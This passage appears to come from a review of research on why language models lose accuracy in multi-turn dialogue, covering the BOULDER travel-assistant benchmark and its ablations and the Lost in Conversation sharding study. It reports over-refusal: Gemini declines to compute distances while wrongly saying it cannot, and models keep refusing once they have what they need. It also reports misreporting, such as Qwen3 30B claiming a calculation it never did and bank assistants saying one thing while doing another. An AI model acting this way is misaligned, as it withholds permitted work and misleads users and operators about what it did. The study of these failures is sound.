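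*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), which tested models that take images as well as text, found the opposite effect on length. Its users revealed a question in pieces, and models often answer before they have the whole request in this setup. In the text conditions, the models' first answers averaged 86 characters, against 18 when the same question came in a single turn. The 18-character answers contained no working for the conversation to remove, and the extra text was padding. Over successive attempts the answers got shorter, while accuracy rose from 0.34 on the first attempt to 0.51 on the sixth and then fell to 0.26 by the tenth.

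Short replies in BOULDER probably lower accuracy because they leave out steps of the arithmetic. Refusals also shorten the average, since a refusal takes one sentence however hard the sum is, so a model that refuses often will have short replies on average even if it doesn't abbreviate its arithmetic. Kartáč and colleagues report average lengths over all replies, so their figures don't separate the two causes. They also tried telling the assistant to take more time when an answer needed reasoning. Some models' scores improved, but the replies got no longer.

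From this evidence, I think reply length most affects answers about prices and train times, which depend on several written steps. Shorter replies do little to explain why a model would invent a closing day.

### Reasoning errors and assistant habits

Multiplying by 0.6 instead of 0.4 is a reasoning error in any setting. Refusing to work out a distance is different, because the model can do it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.98 on distance questions asked on their own. The dialogue prompt tells the model to reply or call a tool, and no tool measures distance. Some operators would want an assistant without such a tool to decline.

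Gemini's refusal was still inaccurate because Gemini wrote that it lacked the ability. Qwen3 30B's message about successfully calculated tickets is harder to justify, since no sensible policy would have an assistant report a calculation it had not done.

The distance scores suggest that refusals account for a large part of the loss on this task, and poor estimates for much of the rest. Command A scored 0 in the dialogue, which means almost none of its replies contained a usable distance, since even a wild guess earns some credit. When Kartáč and colleagues removed the tools and moved the data into the system prompt, Command A scored 0.50 and DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 0.04 to 0.43, but both remained far below their baselines.

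Answering first falls somewhere in between. This style is reasonable for a customer who only wants the price, but it leads to wrong arithmetic. Operators need different remedies for these errors. A distance tool or a sentence in the prompt might fix refusals, while a model that reverses a discount rule needs to check its work or use a calculator.

A benchmark could measure part of this directly by scoring refusals separately from wrong answers. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) does so for yes-or-no questions in conversations of different lengths. It classifies each reply as correct, incorrect or "I don't know" and estimates how the conversation changes the odds of each. BOULDER's extractor already marks replies without an answer, so most of its tasks could be scored this way with little extra work.

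### Counting flips in both directions

Kartáč and colleagues give no frequencies for the eight error types. They call a pattern "common" or say a model does something "often", and they do not report how many replies they read. Their examples show that these errors happen and roughly which models make them, but not how much of the 34-point gap each type accounts for.

Reading only the replies that became wrong in the dialogue raises a separate problem. Suppose a model answers 85 of 100 questions correctly in each setting, and its mistakes in one are independent of its mistakes in the other. About 13 questions would go from right to wrong in the dialogue, and about 13 others from wrong to right. Accuracy is the same in both settings, but someone who read only the first group would have 13 errors to explain and might well find a pattern in them. Greedy decoding does not prevent such flips, because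 a harmless change of wording can change the most probable answer.

The published scores limit how many flips there can have been. If *R* is the number of questions that went from right to wrong and *W* the number that went from wrong to right, then

$$R - W = n(a - d)$$

where *a* and *d* are the scores in the baseline and the dialogue, and *n* is 100 for each task. *W* cannot exceed the number of wrong baseline answers or the number of right dialogue answers. The results are approximate, since the scores include a correction for the extractor's mistakes:

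| Model and task | Alone | In dialogue | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, departure time | 0.98 | 0.64 | 34 to 36 | 0 to 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, hotel price | 0.91 | 0.84 | 7 to 16 | 0 to 9 |
| Qwen3 4B, walking route | 0.61 | 0.24 | 37 to 61 | 0 to 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, departure time | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0 to 2 | 3 to 5 |

Claude's habit of choosing trains that are too early therefore needs an explanation other than chance. The evidence on its hotel prices is less clear, because the published averages fit both 7 answers changing from right to wrong with none changing the other way, and 16 changing to wrong with 9 changing to right. A split as uneven as the first would happen by chance less than 2 per cent of the time, and one as uneven as the second about 23 per cent of the time.

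Gemini's accuracy on departure times improved in the dialogue, so at least three answers went from wrong to right. Reading those replies could show whether the dialogue ever helps a model. The researchers could also reword the baseline question and count how many answers change, to measure how unstable the answers are without the dialogue.

Other evaluators select failures in the same way. *τ-Voice* (2026), a test of assistants that customers speak to, annotated 43 failed conversations in clean audio on tasks that had succeeded in text, and another 48 in realistic noise on tasks that had succeeded in clean audio. This is a sensible way to find out what can go wrong with speech, but the counts have the same bias unless someone also looks at the tasks that succeeded only in audio.

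Selecting only items that went from right to wrong also means that nobody classified the baseline's own mistakes, so some of the eight error types may be just as common there. Even a baseline reply that counts as correct can contain a reasoning error. Command A got its answer of 20 minutes for the Broxbourne trains by dividing the whole four hours by the number of trains, when it should have averaged the intervals between them. Kartáč and colleagues present the reply as correct because it is within a minute of the target.

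### Counts from other dialogue studies

Most studies that count errors in task-oriented dialogue have looked at the dialogue alone. The closest match to BOULDER is *Bridging Reasoning and Action* (2026), which also uses MultiWOZ. In hand-labelled dialogues based on 200 customer goals, it found invented entities or attributes in 23.5 per cent, contradictions in 22 per cent, and violations of the customer's or system's constraints in 17 per cent. In one dialogue, the assistant booked a restaurant that closed at 20:30 for a customer who wanted one open after 21:00.

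These rates fell to 6.5, 7.5 and 5 per cent when a language model acting as a judge questioned the answers before the system used them. This suggests that many such errors are easy to catch by checking the answers again, which fits the finding that models check less in long contexts. But without a single-question baseline, the 23.5 per cent could include errors that the models would also make outside a dialogue.

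The counts depend heavily on the task. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), assistants answer bank customers using about 700 internal documents. A language model explained the failed conversations and grouped them, so the following shares are rough. About 23 per cent involved inefficient searches or unfounded assumptions, and about 14.5 per cent involved products whose terms affect one another, such as a savings bonus that requires a particular credit card. Around 4 per cent came from believing the customer without checking, an error that cannot occur in BOULDER because its customers never make false statements.

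False reports like Qwen3 30B's also occur elsewhere, though evaluators have found few. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) tests telephone assistants for bank cards. In a review of 1,290 failed scoring criteria, the researchers found at least 27 cases (2.1 per cent) in which the assistant told the customer one thing and did another. These cases involved 10 of 11 assistants. The researchers call the review conservative, and it counted only mismatches that the judge's explanation spelled out.

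Any such count also needs the right denominator. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), 61 per cent of conversations with voice assistants contained at least one policy violation. For one system that often stalled, the rate was 48 per cent over all conversations but 63 per cent over those it completed, because a conversation that ends early gives the system less time to break a rule. A count of BOULDER's errors would be skewed in the same way, since a reply that refuses to calculate a distance cannot contain an invented one, and the model that refuses most often would therefore appear to invent distances least often.

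## What happens when turns, role or tools are removed one at a time

To find out which features of the dialogue cause the loss, Kartáč and colleagues reran BOULDER with parts of the setup removed or added. They conclude that the multiple turns cause most of the loss, and that the role prompt and the tools add to it. The evidence is strongest for the turns, but most of the reruns change more than the feature they are named after.

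### What each rerun changes

Two of the six ablations add something to the isolated baseline, and the other four remove something from the dialogue version or add an instruction to it. The concise dialogue, which limits each reply to two short sentences, works as a seventh comparison.

| Rerun | Starts from | Intended change | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with role | Isolated baseline | Adds two sentences from the role prompt | Replies get shorter |
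| Multi-turn baseline | Isolated baseline | Adds the earlier turns of the conversation | The data move to the system prompt, and the question comes last, in the customer's words |
| Fewer domains | Dialogue version | Removes the two kinds of request that the task doesn't need, with their tools | The context gets shorter |
| No tools | Dialogue version | Removes tool schemas and tool calls | The data move to the system prompt |
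| Single-turn dialogue | Dialogue version | Merges the customer's requests into one message | The tools and the assistant's earlier replies go too |
| Longer thinking | Dialogue version | Adds a sentence telling the model to take more time when an answer needs reasoning | Nothing |
| Concise dialogue | Dialogue version | Limits each reply to two short sentences | The model has less room for written working |

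In the Broxbourne question, adding turns also changes the instructions and the position of the train list. In the isolated baseline, the user's message tells the model to calculate how often trains run between 20:00 and midnight, then lists the trains. In the multi-turn baseline, the list is in the system prompt, under a general instruction to answer the user's questions, and the word "calculate" no longer appears. The assistant greets the customer, who asks for Thursday trains. The assistant replies that it found 59 and asks for a preferred time, and the customer then asks how often they run. The model appears to have written the assistant's two short, chatty replies itself.

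The rerun without tools keeps the travel assistant's instructions and the conversation but puts the train list in the system prompt. The prompt also tells the model to confirm any booking in words, which the developer's software will process later. In Kartáč and colleagues' printed example, the prompt has a section on trains but none on restaurants, hotels or attractions. The rerun therefore seems to remove the irrelevant domains too, although the description of the ablation doesn't mention this.

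The single-turn dialogue has no tools and puts both of the customer's requests into one message. Kartáč and colleagues compare it with the full dialogue, which differs in both respects, but comparing it with the multi-turn version without tools isolates the effect of the turns.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 4B

These averages give the eight tasks equal weight. The middle column follows Claude on the sunset question alone.

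| Setting | Claude, all tasks | Claude, sunset question | Qwen3 4B, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated baseline | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Baseline with role | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Multi-turn baseline | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dialogue version | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Fewer domains | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Longer thinking | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| No tools | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Single-turn dialogue | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.72 |

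Each average covers 800 questions, so two averages could differ by up to about 4 points by chance. For a single task, which has 100 questions, the margin is around 12 points.

Claude's accuracy was 17 points lower in the full dialogue than at baseline. Adding the role to the baseline lowered accuracy by 3 points and adding the turns lowered it by 20, so these two effects add up to more than the whole gap even without tools. Starting from the full dialogue instead, removing the tools raised accuracy by less than 1 point and then merging the turns raised it by 6, which together account for only about a third of the gap.

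Oddly, Claude lost more accuracy from the turns alone than from the full dialogue, which contains the same turns and more. Most of the extra loss comes from one task, restaurant opening hours, where Claude's score fell from 1.00 to 0.25 in the multi-turn baseline but was 0.93 in the full dialogue. No other model lost more than 9 points on that task from the turns alone. Kartáč and colleagues don't explain the drop, and it looks more like a problem with the form of the answer than an inability to compare opening times. Without that task, Claude lost 12 points from the turns alone and 18 from the full dialogue. Each of the other seven models lost less from the turns alone than from the full dialogue, even with every task included.

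Qwen3 4B is the weaker model, and it gained 14 points when the tools went, against almost nothing for Claude. Merging the turns gained another 21. Together these recover 35 of the 51 points it lost. In the other direction, the role cost 10 points and the turns 18, so the two additions account for 29 of the 51 before rounding. Much of the rest seems to come from features that do harm only in combination. The distance questions show this best, because three of the reruns have no tools and keep the data in the system prompt:

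| Distance questions, no tools | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 30B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier turns, no travel-assistant instructions | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Travel-assistant instructions, one turn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

Qwen3 4B can work out a distance after several turns of conversation or when instructed to act as a travel assistant, but it mostly fails when both conditions apply. Removing either the earlier turns or the instructions restores its score, so the lost points can't be divided between the two.

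### How strong the evidence on turns is

Adding turns lowered every model's average score by at least about 12 points. Mistral Small lost the most, from 0.84 to 0.54, while Qwen3 235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each lost 15 points. No other rerun moved all eight models as far in the same direction.

The sunset question supports the same conclusion from the other side. Between the version without tools and the single-turn dialogue, the instructions and the data stay the same, and only the customer's messages and the assistant's earlier replies change. All eight models chose the right train more often once the requests came in one message:

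| Model | Several turns, no tools | One turn, no tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Command A 111B | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 671B | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Some of these gains are individually within the range of chance, but an improvement in all eight models is not. Qwen3 4B, Command A and Qwen3 235B improved by 24 to 61 points. Qwen3 4B could already compare the times, since it had marked a 23:07 arrival as later than a 21:18 sunset, but it recommended the train anyway. When the task came in one message, it usually compared the times before recommending anything.

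The pattern is different for departure frequency. The three Qwen models scored between 0.86 and 0.96 in the isolated baseline and the baseline with role, but between 0.52 and 0.73 in the six other settings with detailed scores, including the single-turn dialogue, which has no earlier turns. Qwen3 4B scored 0.55 in the full dialogue, the multi-turn baseline and the single-turn dialogue.

The loss stays the same when the turns are removed, so turns can't be the cause. In the two high-scoring settings, a single message gives the instruction to calculate, followed directly by the list of trains. In all the others, the list is in the system prompt or a tool result, and a customer asks how often the trains run. Either the position of the data or the customer's looser wording could be responsible. The multi-turn baseline has the same differences, so part of its loss on frequency probably has nothing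 to do with the number of turns.

On the sunset question, Claude still scored 0.95 in the single-turn dialogue, which puts the data in the system prompt and uses the customer's own wording. Those two changes had little effect on its accuracy there, so the turns are a much better explanation for its 0.58 in the multi-turn baseline. For the other tasks, it is hard to say how much of the loss comes from the turns.

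### Merging the walking-route requests

Merging the customer's requests should make a question easier, and on most tasks it did. The walking-route questions are the exception:

| Model | Isolated baseline | Multi-turn baseline | Dialogue version | No tools | Single-turn dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
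| Qwen3 30B | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Command A 111B | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 671B | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

In the single-turn dialogue, all eight models score at least 25 points below their baselines. Their scores fall between 0.28 and 0.38, not far above the roughly 0.24 expected from picking an order at random. Claude, which did best in the full dialogue, lost half its score when the requests came in one message. Qwen3 4B and Claude do equally badly in the single-turn test, although they did very differently on the same routes in conversation, so the test probably no longer measures route planning.

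The most likely explanation is that merging removed something the question needs. The walk starts at the hotel the assistant chose, so deleting the assistant's messages would remove that choice unless the merged message names the hotel. But the distance questions also depend on a hotel the assistant chose, and the three Qwen models scored 0.98 or 0.99 on those after merging, so at least the merged distance questions identify the hotel.

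Another possible explanation is that the merged message left out the customer's plan to return to the hotel by taxi, from which the models can infer that the walk ends at the last attraction. Without it, a model might reasonably plan a round trip. A round trip is equally long in either direction, so even a perfect planner would match the expected order at most about half the time. This is a guess, because the merged example that Kartáč and colleagues print is a train question.

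Whatever the cause, it would be safer to exclude the walking routes from any estimate based on the single-turn dialogue. Over the other seven tasks, Claude scored 0.96 in the isolated baseline, 0.81 in the dialogue without tools and 0.91 in the single-turn dialogue. Merging the turns then raises Claude's score by 10 points instead of 6, leaving it only 4 points below its baseline. Qwen3 4B scored 0.92, 0.53 and 0.78 in the same conditions. The faulty task therefore made the turns look less important than they are, which favours Kartáč and colleagues' conclusion.

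### The role prompt

Kartáč and colleagues put the two sentences from the role prompt at the top of the user's message and change nothing else in the baseline, so this rerun isolates the effect of a single change better than the others do.

The role has a small effect on the stronger models. Claude lost 3 points, Qwen3 235B lost between 2 and 3, and DeepSeek V3.2 lost less than 1. Qwen3 4B lost 10, but 80 per cent of that came from the sunset question, where its score fell from 0.95 to 0.29. The other models with a reported score on that question moved by 4 points or fewer. Kartáč and colleagues write in one passage that the role significantly hurts most models and in another that it affects half of them. Half seems closer to the detailed scores.

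Adding the role lowered accuracy most consistently on walking routes. Seven of the eight models did worse with it, by 3 to 18 points, and only Qwen3 4B did slightly better. Ordering several stops takes more written working than any other task in the benchmark, and the role instructions made replies shorter, so the role may lower accuracy by discouraging written working. On distance questions, all eight models still scored 0.98 or higher with the role, so telling a model that it is a travel assistant doesn't by itself make it refuse to measure a distance.

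Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 0.63 to 0.83 on departure frequency when given the role of a friendly travel guide. The role probably made it less likely to reply in Python, which had lowered its baseline.

The two-sentence test covers only a small part of the travel assistant's system prompt, which also describes the tasks, gives the date and sets rules such as when to ask for more preferences. Comparing the multi-turn baseline with the dialogue without tools gives a rough estimate of the whole prompt's effect, because both have the same turns, no tools, and the data in the system prompt. Qwen3 4B scored 0.70 without the travel assistant's instructions and 0.51 with them, and Qwen3 235B scored 0.82 and 0.71. Mistral Small and Gemini lost 5 or 6 points. Claude gained 4, but only because of its strange result on opening hours, and it lost 5 on the other seven tasks. The instructions as a whole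 therefore matter more in conversation than the two-sentence test suggests, though this comparison can't show whether the role or the task rules caused the losses.

The two-sentence limit reduced many models' accuracy only slightly below their accuracy in the ordinary dialogue, so a developer who adds one to a telephone assistant may lose little more accuracy. Telling models to take more time did not make their replies longer, and its effect on accuracy has a peculiar pattern.

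### Map questions improve after unrelated edits

Telling the models to take more time raised the average scores of six models and lowered those of DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nearly all the gains came from the three tasks that use map coordinates (distance, direction and walking route). On the other five tasks, the scores of Claude, the three Qwen models, Mistral Small and Command A changed by about 2 points or less.

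Removing the irrelevant domains had nearly the same effect on the distance questions:

| Distance questions | Dialogue version | Fewer domains | Longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Command A 111B | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 671B | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
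| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

One of these edits deletes half the assistant's instructions and the other adds a sentence about thinking, yet four models reach identical scores with both, and Claude's score doubles each time. Small edits may be enough to make a model calculate distances instead of guessing them. It is at least as likely that something else differed between the main run and the reruns, such as how the prompt explained the coordinates. The statistical correction for the extractor's mistakes probably isn't the cause, because an extractor that was right at least 95 per cent of the time could not account for a 43-point change. Kartáč and colleagues don't discuss the pattern.

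If Claude's true distance score in the dialogue is nearer 0.83 than 0.40, its average loss shrinks from 17 points to 11. Removing the tools would then have lowered its accuracy by 5 points instead of raising it by a fraction of a point, and its gains from fewer domains and longer thinking would mostly disappear. With the same correction, Qwen3 4B would keep about 6 of its 13 points from fewer domains and 10 of its 17 from longer thinking, mainly because it also did better on the direction questions. Command A and DeepSeek V3.2 also had low distance scores in the main dialogue that recovered when the tools were removed. For the same reason, this is weak evidence that the tools caused the low scores, at least for Command A, which scored 0.45 on distance with all the tools in place and one extra sentence in the prompt.

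However, the instruction to take more time lowered scores on the sunset question, from 0.81 to 0.26 for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 0.98 to 0.58 for Gemini. A developer who added it to a travel assistant based on the average would have made the train advice much worse with either model.

### Tools

Across all eight tasks, removing the tools raised accuracy most for Command A, followed by Qwen3 4B (14 points), Qwen3 30B (12), DeepSeek V3.2 (11) and Mistral Small (8). Claude, Qwen3 235B and Gemini gained 2 points or fewer. Only Gemini returned to its baseline, on a few tasks where that baseline was unusually low.

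Claude's near-zero change combines large gains and losses. It gained 23 points on the sunset question and 27 on distance, but lost 28 on direction and 9 on walking routes. Since the data moved to the system prompt at the same time, it's unclear from the rerun whether Claude did better on trains because the tools were gone or because the train list was in a different place. Claude did worse on walking routes even though the move also gathered the locations from several tool results into one block, which ought to help.

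Leaving out the map questions gives a steadier picture, and the version with fewer domains makes a useful middle step, since the rerun without tools appears to drop the irrelevant domains too. These are averages over the other five tasks:

| Model | Dialogue version | Fewer domains | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
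| Qwen3 235B | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Removing the tools clearly helped Mistral Small and Qwen3 30B. Qwen3 4B gained 14 points overall but not on these tasks, where a 31-point fall on hotel prices offset a 26-point rise on ticket prices.

Command A is the most convincing case of tools lowering accuracy. Its ticket-price score was 0.36 in the dialogue, 0.38 with fewer domains and 0.86 without tools, close to its baseline of 0.88. Its hotel-price scores in the same three conditions were 0.48, 0.43 and 0.74. Cutting the instructions and half the tools made little difference, while cutting the rest of the tools restored most of the accuracy. This is consistent with the refusals in its replies.

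Tools reduced accuracy for some of the eight models but not others, and the models that did best in dialogue were hardly affected. Kartáč and colleagues say they can't tell why tools reduce accuracy. A travel assistant with tools has to choose at every turn between writing a reply and writing a tool call, and the tool schemas also make its context longer. Removing the tools removes both the choice and the schemas, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

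The version with fewer domains shortens the context but leaves the second duty in place. On the tasks without a map, it lowered the scores of Qwen3 30B and Qwen3 235B and raised those of Mistral Small and Command A by about 4 points. Shortening the prompt therefore did not reliably help, which is slight evidence for the second duty as the explanation. But a train search can return 59 trains with times and prices, so removing a few schemas may barely shorten the context, in which case the rerun hardly tests length. The version without tools doesn't completely remove the second duty, because the model still has to confirm bookings in a form that software can process.

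Other studies suggest that both explanations are possible. In *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), adding an unnecessary tool turned 1,056 of 2,945 previously correct answers into wrong ones, often without any tool call. Rodionov and colleagues found that accuracy also fell after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare, which gave the model nothing extra to do. To separate the two explanations, BOULDER would need a version that replaces the tool schemas with irrelevant text of the same length.

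## Lost in Conversation: one request revealed over several turns

In BOULDER, the customer's last message is a complete question. Real customers often start with a vague request and add details as they think of them. To test the effect of this habit, Laban and colleagues split single requests over several turns. This lowered scores by an average of 39 per cent across 15 models and six kinds of task. They called the effect "lost in conversation" because models that went wrong early rarely recovered.

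### Cutting an instruction into shards

One instruction asks for 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5 on Spotify, and the model has to answer with API calls. In the conversational form, the user asks for a 35-minute playlist, then for some Taylor Swift, then for some Maroon 5. The user doesn't specify 20 minutes of Taylor Swift until the fourth message, and gives the other 15 to Maroon 5 in the fifth. Laban and colleagues call splitting an instruction this way sharding, and each piece a shard.

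A language model drafted the shards. It split each instruction into segments and reworded them so that the first stated the overall goal and the others made sense in any order. Laban and colleagues then ran ten trials with the original instruction, ten with all the shards listed in one message, and ten with the list shuffled. They dropped any instruction for which either list scored less than 80 per cent of the original's score. Two of them checked every remaining set by hand. This left 627 instructions:

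| Task | What the model has to write | Instructions | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A Python function | 100 | Right or wrong, by running tests |
| Database | A query in SQL, a database language | 107 | Right or wrong, by running the query |
| Actions | API calls | 105 | Right or wrong, against reference calls |
| Math | The answer to a school word problem | 103 | Right or wrong |
| Data-to-text | A caption for a table | 120 | 0 to 100, by overlap with human captions |
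| Summary | A summary of 20 documents, with citations | 92 | 0 to 100, by a language model |

OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. It saw all the shards and the conversation so far, and revealed at most one shard per turn, choosing the one that fitted best and lightly rewording it. If the assistant asked how long the playlist should be, the user could reply with the shard about length. GPT-4o-mini also sorted the assistant's replies into types such as clarifying questions, refusals and full answers, and only full answers were scored. The conversation ended when the assistant gave a correct answer or the user ran out of shards.

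The 15 models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each one attempted every instruction ten times in each setting, which came to more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000.

### FULL, CONCAT and SHARDED

The main experiment has three settings. In FULL, the isolated baseline, the model gets the original instruction in one message. In SHARDED, the dialogue version, it gets one shard per turn. In CONCAT, it gets all the shards in one message as a bulleted list, which keeps the new wording without the multiple turns.

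Rewording alone lowered scores only slightly. CONCAT scores averaged about 95 per cent of FULL scores, while SHARDED scores averaged 61 per cent. The drop from rewording was larger for the weakest models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 13B, whose CONCAT scores were 92 and 87 per cent of their FULL scores.

Laban and colleagues had already removed the instructions on which rewording lowered accuracy most, so the 95 per cent figure isn't evidence that rewording is harmless in general. For the instructions they kept, though, it is good evidence that something other than the wording caused the loss in SHARDED.

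In the Actions task, the system prompt also describes the same functions in all three settings. Averaged over the 15 models, Actions scores were 90.0 in FULL, 89.5 in CONCAT and 50.8 in SHARDED. The presence of tools therefore cannot explain the drop of about 39 points in SHARDED. A very long context cannot explain it either, since most tasks took up fewer than 8,000 tokens.

CONCAT and SHARDED differ in the number of turns and in how much the model knows during the early ones. A small translation experiment tries to separate these two effects. The user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, and the model translated everything it had so far. GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 in FULL and 42.1 in SHARDED, and GPT-4o scored 35.9 and 40.9. Splitting the task over several turns did not lower scores when the model could finish each part as it arrived. The scoring method, which counts overlapping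 words and phrases, may have missed errors that span sentences.

Laban and colleagues also took 31 instructions with eight shards each and merged them into fewer shards. Two shards were enough to cause a large loss, so they conclude that the number of shards matters little. This conclusion fits GPT-4o-mini better than GPT-4o. The gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs on the same instruction was 19 points with one shard, 49 with two and 71 with eight, so further splitting still made the model less predictable.

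### Average performance, aptitude and unreliability

Because each model attempted an instruction ten times, Laban and colleagues could measure how much its results varied. If run *i* scores $S_i$ out of 100, they calculate three figures for each instruction and average them over all the instructions:

$$P = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} S_i \qquad A = \text{90th percentile of } S \qquad U = A - \text{10th percentile of } S$$

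*P* is the average performance. *A*, called aptitude in the paper, is roughly how well the model does in a good run. *U* is the unreliability, the difference in performance between a good run and a bad one.

Two models with the same average score can differ in aptitude and unreliability. Suppose both average 60 over ten instructions. One always solves six of them and never solves the other four, so its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. The other solves nine of them about two times in three and never solves the tenth, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

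Aptitude fell by an average of 16 per cent from FULL to SHARDED, while unreliability rose by 112 per cent, from about 24 points to 50. Stronger models were also more reliable in FULL, but not in SHARDED, where nearly every model's unreliability was between 44 and 56 points.

Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mostly keep their ability but become less reliable, though this depends somewhat on how the two are measured. Four of the six tasks are scored as right or wrong, and on those an instruction that a model solves in three runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100, the same as one it solves every time. A fall from ten successes to three therefore leaves aptitude unchanged and counts entirely as unreliability. The result shows that models could often still solve the problem, but not that they would solve it for most customers.

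### GPT-4.1's loss as 27 points, 36 per cent and 38 per cent

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had the following average scores:

| Task | FULL | SHARDED | Drop in points | Drop in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96.6 | 72.6 | 24.0 | 25 |
| Database | 93.0 | 46.0 | 47.0 | 51 |
| Actions | 94.7 | 62.9 | 31.8 | 34 |
| Data-to-text | 54.6 | 28.6 | 26.0 | 48 |
| Math | 91.7 | 70.7 | 21.0 | 23 |
| Summary | 26.5 | 13.3 | 13.2 | 50 |
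| Average | 76.2 | 49.0 | 27.2 | 38 |

The average score falls from 76.2 to 49.0, an absolute drop of 27 points and a relative drop of 36 per cent. The 38 per cent in the last cell is the average of the six percentages above it. It is higher because Summary, which has a low starting score, counts as much as any other task.

The headline figure of 39 per cent is the same kind of average, taken over all 15 models. It is a relative drop, so it shouldn't be compared directly with BOULDER's average gap of 36 percentage points. Dividing that gap by BOULDER's average baseline of about 0.90 gives a relative drop of 40 per cent.

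### Which side the scoring favours

The model has one attempt in FULL and CONCAT, but in SHARDED it can answer at every turn, and the best answer counts. If it correctly guesses a missing detail in the second turn, it gets full marks and the conversation ends before it can revise its answer. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that this favours the multi-turn side, so this scoring probably makes their measured gap too small.

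Another rule works the other way, counting a conversation as a failure if the user has run out of shards and the model still hasn't committed to an answer. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reports that on the math problems this happened in 22 per cent of conversations for Llama 3.1 8B, 13 per cent for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 5 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B. Some of the loss therefore comes from models that are still asking questions or refusing when they already have everything they need. BOULDER's refusals are a similar problem.

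*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* scored only the final reply, which removed the advantage of repeated attempts, and also tested newer models on the same 627 instructions. The gaps, averaged over the six tasks, were 13.7 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3 14B. The loss persists in 2026, though it is smallest in one of the newest models.

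The stricter scoring should have widened the gap, yet GPT-4o's gap in the original experiment was 28 points. The rerun also used one run per instruction instead of ten, and a temperature of 0 instead of 1. (Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at 0 it picks the most probable one.) Because all of these changed at once, we can't tell from GPT-4o's two figures how much the scoring rule matters.

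### Four proposed causes

Laban and colleagues looked for patterns in their conversations and propose four causes.

The models answer too early. On the code and math tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first gave a full answer in the opening fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. The model scored lower when it answered early even though it had more attempts.

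Models also rely too much on their own earlier answers. If a model fills a playlist with guesses, those guesses often remain in the final version. Answers grew longer with each attempt, and the final ones were 20 to 300 per cent longer than the single-message answers. Even correct solutions were padded, with Python functions averaging 850 characters in SHARDED and 668 in FULL.

The third cause is that models neglect the middle of the conversation. This shows in the summary task, where the user provides new documents at each turn and the model has to cite them. After eight turns, 20 per cent of the citations were to documents from the last turn and 13 per cent to documents from the first, but only 8 per cent each to documents from turns two and three.

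Finally, the models write too much. When Laban and colleagues sorted the ten runs of each instruction by average reply length, the shortest fifth scored 40.7 and the longest 35.6. Actions was the exception, with the shortest replies scoring lowest. In BOULDER, short replies went with wrong answers, but its last reply answers a complete question and needs written working, whereas a long early reply to an incomplete request contains guesses. The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote replies about a third longer than the others and lost just as much accuracy.

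These findings are correlational. Harder instructions might cause both long replies and wrong answers, although the analysis by length partly controls for this by comparing runs of the same instruction. Two later studies tested the second cause directly by editing the model's earlier replies.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MAIGO*, recorded conversations with Qwen2.5 7B, deleted all its earlier replies, left the user's messages as they were, and had it write the last reply again:

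| Task | With its own earlier replies | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 16.8 | 54.5 |
| Database | 38.2 | 43.2 |
| Math | 60.2 | 78.0 |
| Code | 74.4 | 79.9 |

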